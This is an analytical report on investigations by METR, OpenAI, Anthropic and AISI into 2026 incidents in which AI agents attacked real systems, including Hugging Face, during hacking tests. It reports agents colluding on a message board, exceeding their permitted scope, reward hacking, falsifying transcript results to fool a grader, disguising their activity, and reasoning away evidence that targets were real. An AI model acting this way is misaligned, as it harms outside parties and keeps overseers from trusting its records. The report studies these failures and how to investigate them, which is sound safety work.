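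METR concludes from the final check that its transcripts cover agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since the interval starts at about 95%. METR's lower estimate, that it has a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board, fits the 93 exact matches. Most of the rest fell in stretches that resets or early cut-offs had removed. (METR's breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, perhaps because a message that a background script sent after a transcript ended fits two of the categories.)

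The check also depends on the board being a reliable basis for comparison. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server, which METR did not examine carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services. An agent that helped attack Hugging Face without using the board would appear in neither record.

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a bigger problem than their number. Such a search is a natural way to begin and finds the culprits quickly, but it selects evidence that fits the story investigators already expect, and so tends to confirm it. The search probably missed agents that discussed the attack and declined to join, and agents that worked on some other forbidden project.

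A set of agents chosen for signs of the attack is a poor basis for measuring how readily agents joined in, because nearly every agent in it will have joined. With the larger set, METR could take the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and follow what each did next. Over 90% joined, and because these agents weren't chosen for signs of the attack, that figure reflects their behavior rather than the 
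search criteria.

The larger set admitted any agent that used the message board during the dates in scope, including agents that had nothing to do with the attack, and METR could test the result. The set still has its own bias, because it leaves out those of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. The 90% therefore describes agents that had already joined a group of cheats, and isn't the chance that the model would attack a company when working alone.

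On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with what it had already supplied. OpenAI offered the more complete set on 12 August, along with its replication and the unflattering figure of 30%.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. Without those timestamps, METR could not have established who found something first, or whether a message came before or after the action it seemed to prompt.

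METR estimated the time of each step from clues in the transcripts. An agent sometimes learned the real time, for example by running a clock command or receiving a dated reply from a website (often through internet access it wasn't supposed to have). METR used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time as 10:00, and saw it again 20 steps later as 10:10, the fifth step would get 10:02:30. The method treats every step as equally long, so one program that ran for eight minutes could make the estimated times of nearby steps wrong.

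To test this, METR hid known times one at a time and estimated each from those around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes. METR acknowledges that these figures make the method look better than it is, because known times come in clusters and so most of the tests had another known time close by. Near the beginning or end of a transcript, an estimate could be wrong by hours.

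In a better test, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were METR's fixed points, which were right to within seconds, and the other ten were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes.

The chronologies published by METR and OpenAI give similar times for three events. METR says an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 UTC on 10 July, and OpenAI says 09:41. METR puts the first reading of files from a Hugging Face server at 04:40 the next morning, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. They put the first command an agent ran there at about 16:00 and 16:07 respectively. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had commented on METR's drafts, so the two chronologies are not wholly independent.

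The times are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but not always which agent acted first. At least three agents appear to have falsified part of a transcript earlier than the agent whose method spread, and METR says that inaccurate times are one possible explanation.

### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contain results that an agent deliberately falsified. METR describes every case it found as a small test that was easy to notice. In one, a harmless command appears to have printed a different word from the one it should have.

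The agents wanted to fool an automated judge that they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's set expressed a clear interest in tampering, but METR found only rare and weak signs that any wanted to deceive people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) lists the 7% under the heading that agents tried to cover their tracks. That heading is accurate, as long as readers remember that the agents thought an automated judge was checking their transcripts.

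The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board. Agents also tried to change existing entries in their transcripts. Some edited log files they could reach, but the transcripts METR read did not come from those files.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two organizations may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may mean only that no attempt changed a log after it was written. Until OpenAI explains the discrepancy, METR's finding deserves more weight because METR provides a count and examples.

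Small tests like these do not upset the main account of the attack, but they do affect how far an investigator can trust a transcript. METR found no sign that agents had tampered with their reasoning. The results of the commands an agent issued are less trustworthy than its reasoning and the commands themselves, because they come back through a workspace that the agent may control. In these cases, an agent had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so its transcript showed what it had done.

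METR thinks large-scale falsification is unlikely because it would have expected to find moderately ambitious cases too, and it found none. This argument is fair for the period METR studied but weaker for what came later. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the systems running the package server and could have changed the message board's contents before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR doubts that they did but can't rule it out.

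Developers can protect a transcript against later edits by sending each entry straight to storage that no agent can reach, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change. That would not have caught these cases, because the results were already false when they entered the transcript. To catch them, a developer needs a second log of the commands that ran, made outside the agent's workspace.

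Records from another organisation are even better evidence. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account OpenAI's agents had used for storage. An agent could have faked this agreement only by altering both companies' records in matching ways.

### Using AI to read the evidence

A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if METR's 1,300 transcripts had averaged only that length, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all once.

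The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. In each of twelve searches, the model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then studied the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports for the investigators. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity at first interfered with this work because the evidence was full of hacking, and the company had to switch them off for METR.

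The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches. They also found serious mistakes in the analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten examples, of which three to six were real.

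The AI analysts were also too ready to believe the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, labelled as routine diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR worries that this credulity made its assessment of the agents' honesty too favourable, and that the analysts may also have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were.

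A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized the investigation for, among other things, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. It also notes that reading about agents colluding might have made the model more likely to collude.

The investigators argue that they could not have done similar work in the time they had without AI. They improved the results somewhat by rewording their instructions to the AI, and checked by hand where they could. They concede that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that they are less sure of their account than they would be for an incident with few enough records to read in full.

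This defence of the method is convincing, because three people without AI would have read a few transcripts closely and missed most of what the agents did together. But some findings are more reliable than others. Counts of messages on the board and quoted examples that an investigator has read barely depend on the AI's judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less reliable, because it depends on a credulous AI having noticed every case. OpenAI's researchers told METR that they had the same impression, but their scans for severe deception were still running.

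Investigators could measure this weakness by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the AI finds. They could also read a random sample themselves. If they find no deception in 100 random passages, they can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of passages. METR's staff read some random passages, but mostly they read what an AI analyst had picked out.

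Using another company's model would remove the worst conflict of interest, though the developer would have to let a rival's product read its models' hidden reasoning. A developer that refuses could offer one of its own older models that had no part in the incident. The older model would still make any mistakes that the company's models have in common, so human sampling would be more important.

Human checking also requires continued access to the evidence. METR wrote much of its report away from OpenAI's offices, when it no longer had access to the transcripts. It lost track of which agent had written one of the passages it quoted. It also could not confirm that an agent had carried out a risky experiment the agent seemed to have agreed to.

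There are good reasons not to let investigators take all the evidence away with them. METR sorts the data it holds into four classes of sensitivity, and puts hidden chains of thought in the second highest and information about internal incidents in the highest. METR also reports that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If the transcripts have to stay with the developer, the investigators should record which transcript each quoted passage comes from and where it appears, and should keep the right to return and check the passages until the report is published.

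## Working out why the system behaved as it did

Good records show what an agent did, but investigators still have to explain why. A factor counts as a cause if the incident would have been less likely, or less serious, without it. Most incidents have several causes, so investigators usually work in stages. They put the events in order, list the factors that may have contributed, write down competing explanations, and look for a test in which those explanations predict different results.

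The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents is simple enough to follow through every stage. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was attacking a practice machine when it accidentally gave the machine a conflicting network address and lost contact with it. The model recognised that it could not finish and tried to abort the task, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. Meanwhile it looked for other ways to reach its target, found a route to the internet, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

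The contributing factors lie in the model, the setting and the organisation. The written reasoning that Anthropic examined contains nothing about whether the model had permission. The setting included an open internet connection, a broken abort command, and instructions that did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs of what was real and could not be solved within its limits.

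At least three explanations fit these facts. The model may have mistaken the outsider's machine for part of the exercise. It may have been willing to continue no matter who owned the machine. Or it may have had no way to stop. Replaying the incident with a working abort command would help test the third explanation, because a model that had only lacked a way to stop would use the command.

Anthropic tried something similar with the internal research model from another of its incidents. It added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When replays began at the moment the model's target disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. When they began later, as the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. Having no permitted way to stop was therefore an important cause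 of the model's actions, though it seems to have mattered less once the model had begun looking for another way to finish.

### How the method shapes the answer

Investigators tend to find the kinds of cause that their method directs them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) named this tendency in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals. All eight manuals assumed that a complicated chain of causes leads to an accident, and they generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information. The study concluded that the causes an inquiry reports reflect such assumptions about how accidents happen, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix. It did not compare rival teams investigating the same accident, so it cannot show how many causes investigators miss.

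In the investigations of the July attack on Hugging Face, what each group found largely reflected what it was looking for. METR had agreed to answer questions about the agents, and its explanation centred on the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's security staff traced a series of software flaws, while its alignment researchers identified patterns of misalignment. Before searching old training runs for those patterns, the researchers made their monitoring tools better at detecting the kinds of behaviour they had already seen in the incident. This was a sensible way to find earlier examples of that behaviour, but it would probably miss a contributing habit that nobody had thought of.

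The organisation gets the least attention. OpenAI reports that it had not extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the tests involved, and that the leaders handling the July outage did not know what another team had noticed in May. Why the information never reached them is a different kind of question from why an agent attacked a company, and reading more transcripts can't answer it.

### Rival explanations of the July attack

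OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns. One is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Models like these go through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, so they become more likely to repeat a trick that earns a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

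Another pattern is persistence on tasks that seem impossible. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the 898 in the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This means that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

That is a very strong association, but it does not show that having an impossible task led agents to the board. An agent stops when it solves its task, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also reports that the agents behind the incident mostly used an enormous amount of reasoning. To separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of time, researchers would need to compare agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks after the same number of hours.

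A target that was never solved isn't necessarily impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of targets are impossible, which is more than the 22% that were never solved. Some of the correct answers OpenAI's models gave on other tasks may therefore have come from cheating, since OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right.

The third pattern, unauthorised communication, also became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI trains some agents to work together using approved tools. It believes agents without those tools carried this behaviour over to other channels.

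Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning, correctly, that it should not harm real infrastructure. An agent it did not know then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them. It has good reason to doubt that they were looking for the answers, because the agents already had them. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task from published information, and another later confirmed that it worked.

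The agents did not submit those flags because they understood the ExploitGym paper to mean that the grader would fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since its transcript would show that it had. Another copy of the flag was not much use to a poisoned agent, but details of the grader might help it fake a legitimate solution.

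To check the agents' motives, METR had an AI analyst read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. The analyst classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for a solution or for records of other agents' attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials. At least 86 agents therefore received both of the two most common labels. When asked for each agent's main motive, the analyst chose the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it points out that an agent could want another agent's records in order to learn about scoring.

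The labels support METR's view only moderately. The timing is better evidence, because some agents were still working on the attack days after they had obtained the right flag. OpenAI acknowledges this too, and calls the episode a failed "metagame", its term for models reasoning about how they are trained or tested in order to score higher. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, and attacking a company gained them nothing. The two accounts differ less than their summaries do, though a developer that read only the phrase about looking up solutions might conclude that hiding the answers would be enough.

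Neither motive fully explains why some agents gave up their own chance of success. Several tried to crash their target programs so that others could learn whether a replacement would load, even though a failed attempt would almost certainly make them fail the task. METR found agents sharing discoveries freely and did not notice any trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. An agent that cared only about its score should not behave like this. But the agents that took these risks often believed that they were already poisoned, and so had little to lose by helping the others. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An investigator could test whether loyalty to the group or this calculation drove the decision by replaying it with an agent that had a good chance of passing.

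The best experimental evidence on the role of reward hacking comes from Anthropic, which built a simplified simulation of the attack. A model faced a hacking task with no honest solution and could find a message board where other agents had left notes on attacking a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs (error range about 26 to 52%), while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

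This experiment is much closer to a test of cause than a rising line on a training chart, because Anthropic changed the training and observed a different result. But it used another company's model, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic kept the exploits easy to measure willingness rather than skill. The result makes reward hacking a plausible cause of what OpenAI's model did, but doesn't show how much of the July attack reward hacking explains.

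OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show which one caused the drop.

### Misalignment or confusion

A confused model has a false belief and would stop if someone corrected it, while a reckless one would carry on. The two can look identical in a transcript, especially if the model writes down a false belief that happens to excuse what it is inclined to do. This is how Anthropic made its July mistake about the Claude incidents.

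Replays can help investigators tell possible explanations apart. In Anthropic's September assessment, the researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited something the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. Usually another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and an AI grader counted how often the model still took the harmful action. When one edit is the only difference between two sets of replays, investigators can attribute a change in behaviour to that edit.

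| Model and moment | Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the malicious package | Evidence that the systems are real | It says the target may be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acts in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5, before publishing the package | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It never uses the original route, but looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
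| Internal research model, where it originally stopped | None | It stops within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model, same moment | A fictional company name in place of the real one | It never stops |
| Internal research model, same moment | Reasoning that begins by stating that the target is real | It always stops |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | It engages with the company's system in 69% |
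| Opus 4.7, same moment | A registration record for a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | A notice that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | A firm message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 looks the most confused of the three, but its confusion was about permission. It had already identified the company as real, so further proof of that made no difference, but a notice about permission did. The confusion was also negligent, because Opus 4.7 raised the question of who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic's researchers asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

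Mythos 5's result in the first row of the table is hard to explain as simple confusion. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them. But the model attacked just as often even when it had become far more willing to say that the target might be real. It stopped only when it was told outright that the target was real.

An agent that needs such certainty before it stops is reckless. Suppose that finishing the exercise has a benefit *B* and that attacking a real company does harm *H*. An agent that puts the chance of a real target at *p* should stop once *p* is greater than roughly *B*/*H*. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, it should stop at about 1%. At one point Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 for its estimate, and it gave 5%. They asked why it was continuing, and it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, or less. Across all the cases in which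 the model had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this question 56% of the time by retreating to certainty that everything was simulated, and 7% of the time by stopping or limiting its actions.

Further tests suggest that the model's own earlier actions distorted its judgement. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. That difference isn't large, but a model that was merely confused should admit possible harm equally often in both cases.

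Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect would help explain how an agent can understand a limit and still break it later.

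The internal research model behaved better in the actual incident, where it recognised a real company and withdrew. This may have been luck, because it did so in only 5.5% of the replays from that moment. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and can't find out from a single transcript in which the model stopped.

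Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. Anthropic did this with a tool that turns them into short written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the descriptions contained some sign that the model was representing the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model was dishonest, because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

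Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Comparisons between replays deserve at least as much weight for questions of cause, because they don't depend on the model understanding its own motives or reporting them honestly. Written reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't. An investigator who relies on AI reviewers should run them both with and without the reasoning.

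Replays also have limits. The simulated responses are imperfect, and a model restarted in the middle of an attack already has a plan that it may just continue. AI graders counted most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

In October 2026, AISI published replays of its own incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 in these replays that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So it could make the right moral judgement and still fail to act on it. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month.

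AISI's result looks worse than Anthropic's in September, when an unambiguous statement stopped the model from using its original route. But the scenarios were different, and the reminder experiment shows that the position of a warning can greatly change its effect. Given both sets of replays, confusion about what was real is a poor explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour. The replays also suggest that telling a model the truth about its surroundings is an unreliable way to restrain it.

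### When the model suspects a test

Investigators use a replay to see what a model would do in the real situation, but the model may recognize that the replay is a simulation and behave differently. This is a particular problem for the 2026 incidents, because one of the things investigators are trying to explain is what the model believed was real.

The difficulty is clearest in the tests that Anthropic built from scratch. Each model was given a hacking task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a simulated internet. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package, in 82%. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first correctly described their surroundings as simulated.

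The overall rate of harm, *h*, depends on how often the model decides that the setting is fake. If *s* is the share of runs in which it does, *f* is the rate of harm in those runs and *r* is the rate in the others, then

*h* = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

For the newer models *r* was zero in these tests, so all of their 31% or 33% came from runs that they judged to be fake. A model that recognises simulations accurately would have a much lower *s* on the real internet, and the test would exaggerate the danger. A model like Mythos 5 might have a high *s* there too, because it explains away evidence that the setting is real. It is encouraging that the newer models judged the setting to be fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and did less harm when they judged it fake, but nobody can convert 33% into a real-world rate without knowing *s* in the real world.

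Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. In AISI's October replays, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 did, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better values, or they may behave well when they think someone is watching. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways, so this comparison cannot separate these explanations.

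Even an edit meant to make a replay more realistic can raise suspicion. The line that stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route described a host as "not a range replica", meaning not a copy built for a hacking exercise, and real servers rarely carry such a label.

One remedy is to build a test and then check whether models can recognise it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for producing test runs that models cannot reliably tell from real use. This is probably harder for an incident involving the open internet, where a replica has to simulate strangers as well as software convincingly. Anthropic suspects that models sometimes recognised its simulations because messages from supposed humans were written by AI.

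Investigators can also start a new model partway through another model's transcript, so that it has less reason to doubt that the situation is real. Before the summer's incidents came to light, AISI used a related method to test whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. Its good result on the sabotage test evidently did not mean that it would check whose system it was attacking.

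Results can also vary a lot between transcripts. When Anthropic put Opus 5 in Mythos 5's place just before the decision to publish the malicious package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. When it replaced the internal research model at the point where that model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Replaying only the first transcript would have made Opus 5 look much safer.

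### Looking for the cause in training

Investigators can use replays to identify what triggers a behaviour, but they have to study the model's training to find out how it acquired the tendency. Usually only the developer can study the training.

Anthropic searched the training records of its recent models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the episodes it examined. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. In its incident, Mythos 5 used the excuse that bad behaviour was acceptable because the setting was simulated. The same excuse appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Most of these were faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and the websites and applications in them really were simulated.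 The model may have learned to assume that its setting was simulated, which was nearly always true in training, and then made the same assumption on the real internet.

Anthropic also chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one of them on a few tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks it. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

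To test the effect of these tasks, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of them. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. This is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning.

It is weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 behaved so badly. Several older Claude models had worse average scores for biased reasoning but did far less harm in the simulated hacking task. Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have contributed, perhaps greater persistence or ability. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models in a related sandbox-escape test, but it has not confirmed this and reports no single root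 cause.

### Did the agents do what the set-up asked?

Some observers see little point in this search for faults in the models. They argue that a tester who gives a model a hacking task, removes its safety filters and leaves it connected to the internet should expect hacking. Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" for these reasons. In a statement quoted by The Record, AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", though it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet and that, in August, it was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

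The argument is strongest for the incidents where the tester left the limits vague. None of Anthropic's four sets of instructions stated which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. A person might also have mistaken the company for the target, at least for the first few minutes. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

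It works less well for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told each agent in its instructions to use one specific weakness in its target, and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this and spent days trying to get round it. METR found many of them writing that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. A few agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". None of the agents in METR's transcripts tried to alert a human.

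A request to hack something explains only part of what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. According to Scientific American, when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. A permissive set-up made this possible, but AISI had not asked the agent to deceive anybody.

In the replays, the model and the set-up each made a large difference, which counts against blaming either alone for the incidents. In the same simulated hacking task, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5, another Claude model, did so in 12%, a difference that has to come largely from the models. Changing the set-up also mattered, because a working exit or an explicit ban on access could stop an attack completely. An inquiry that changes only the model or only the set-up will therefore tend to find whichever it changed responsible.

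## Reviewing, redacting and publishing the report

The organisation under investigation is usually the first to read the draft report. The terms of reference determine what it may do next. Nearly all agreements let it correct facts, which is useful because outsiders who have spent a few days with unfamiliar systems will get some details wrong. It may also comment on tone and emphasis, though the investigators can ignore those comments. If it has a right to redact, it can remove information before publication even if the investigators object. Some agreements require the organisation's approval to publish, which gives it a veto. It can also delay a report by replying slowly.

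METR has worked under several of these arrangements. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. The companies in its May 2026 risk report had no such right, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. Other agreements still require approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA places SecureBio in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it needs the company's permission to publish.

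### From first draft to publication

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of this stage, because METR published a dated history of its drafts.

| August 2026 | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI sends the investigators the partial draft they wrote on its premises. They edit it elsewhere and submit it that evening. |
| 2 | OpenAI comments. METR submits a much-changed version late that evening. |
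| 7 | METR submits an expanded report after its second visit. |
| 12 | OpenAI returns comments and redactions. |
| 13 | METR submits a revised version. |
| 19 | METR submits another expanded report after its third visit. |
| 20 | OpenAI returns comments and redactions. |
| 21 | METR sends back a version that incorporates them. |
| 24 | OpenAI sends redactions and final edits. |
| 26 | METR and OpenAI publish their reports. |

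METR submitted six versions in three weeks. OpenAI replied with four rounds of comments, at least three of which included redactions, and took at most five days over each round. Most of the time between the first draft and publication was spent collecting and analysing more evidence, so there is no sign that OpenAI used the review to delay the report.

If OpenAI had cleared the draft of 1 August at once, the public would have had an outside report more than three weeks earlier, but that report would have been worse. In the draft, the investigators wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions, partly because the full copy of the message board had arrived late on their last day.

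When investigators add evidence between drafts, the newest findings get the least review. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified results in their own transcripts. It had three days to write this up, and OpenAI saw the finding only in the last two rounds of review.

### What OpenAI removed

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, saying the rest would expose its intellectual property. METR included paraphrases of some of the others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of.

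The paraphrases are easier to read than the originals, but they may make an agent's reasoning look clearer than it was. In one raw excerpt, an agent wonders whether a scorer will see its reasoning: "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." It is hard to tell what the agent concluded. One of METR's paraphrases reads, "The fetched paths of other users are in the cache," which is clear, but the original may not have been. This hardly matters for a simple observation about a server. But if the question is whether an agent understood that it was doing wrong, readers need the agent's own words, because a small change in phrasing could make it look more deliberate or more confused than it was.

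OpenAI also removed figures on the length of the transcripts, part of the name one agent had chosen for itself, and some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model. Losing that context is probably the most serious, because the terms of reference already kept METR from investigating how training had produced the behaviour, and another researcher might have used the context to pursue the question.

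METR calculated that container resets had erased 7.5% of agents' running time after they found the message board. It believes this overstates the lost activity and published an estimate of 3 to 4% instead. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the reduction, along with METR's method for working out how long the resets lasted, so readers can't check whether METR was right to roughly halve its figure. METR's check of 100 messages offers some reassurance, since only two of them came from stretches lost to resets.

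METR put a redaction summary statement at the top of its report. METR and OpenAI had tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and the statement lets METR warn readers if it thinks anything important was left undescribed. In this case, METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text points out.

If METR draws a conclusion and marks no redaction near it, readers can infer from this statement that METR does not think hidden evidence would change the conclusion. Without the statement, they would have to guess whether redactions affected each conclusion. But the statement doesn't mean that METR marked every removal, and METR itself judged what was "important" to its answers to seven agreed questions. A technical detail that has no bearing on those answers could still matter a great deal to someone studying a different question, such as why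 OpenAI's monitoring failed.

The statement also doesn't show why a company removed something. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, not only intellectual property. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems also has to think about its legal position. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate. There is no evidence that OpenAI redacted anything to protect its legal position, but a right limited to trade secrets, security details and personal data would have ruled that out.

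### How dependence on access can soften a report

Redactions are easier to disclose than other kinds of company influence, because the investigators know exactly what the company took out. OpenAI also gave other feedback, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The earlier drafts were private, so readers can't compare them with the published text.

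In an unusually frank footnote, METR admits that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders affected its judgement calls. It explains that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", but stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. The disclosure fits METR's stated policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

To see how this pressure works, suppose that a critical sentence is worth *s* to readers, that keeping it lowers the chance of a future invitation by *d*, and that a future investigation would be worth *V*. An investigator who wants to do the most good overall will keep the sentence only if

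*s* > *d* × *V*

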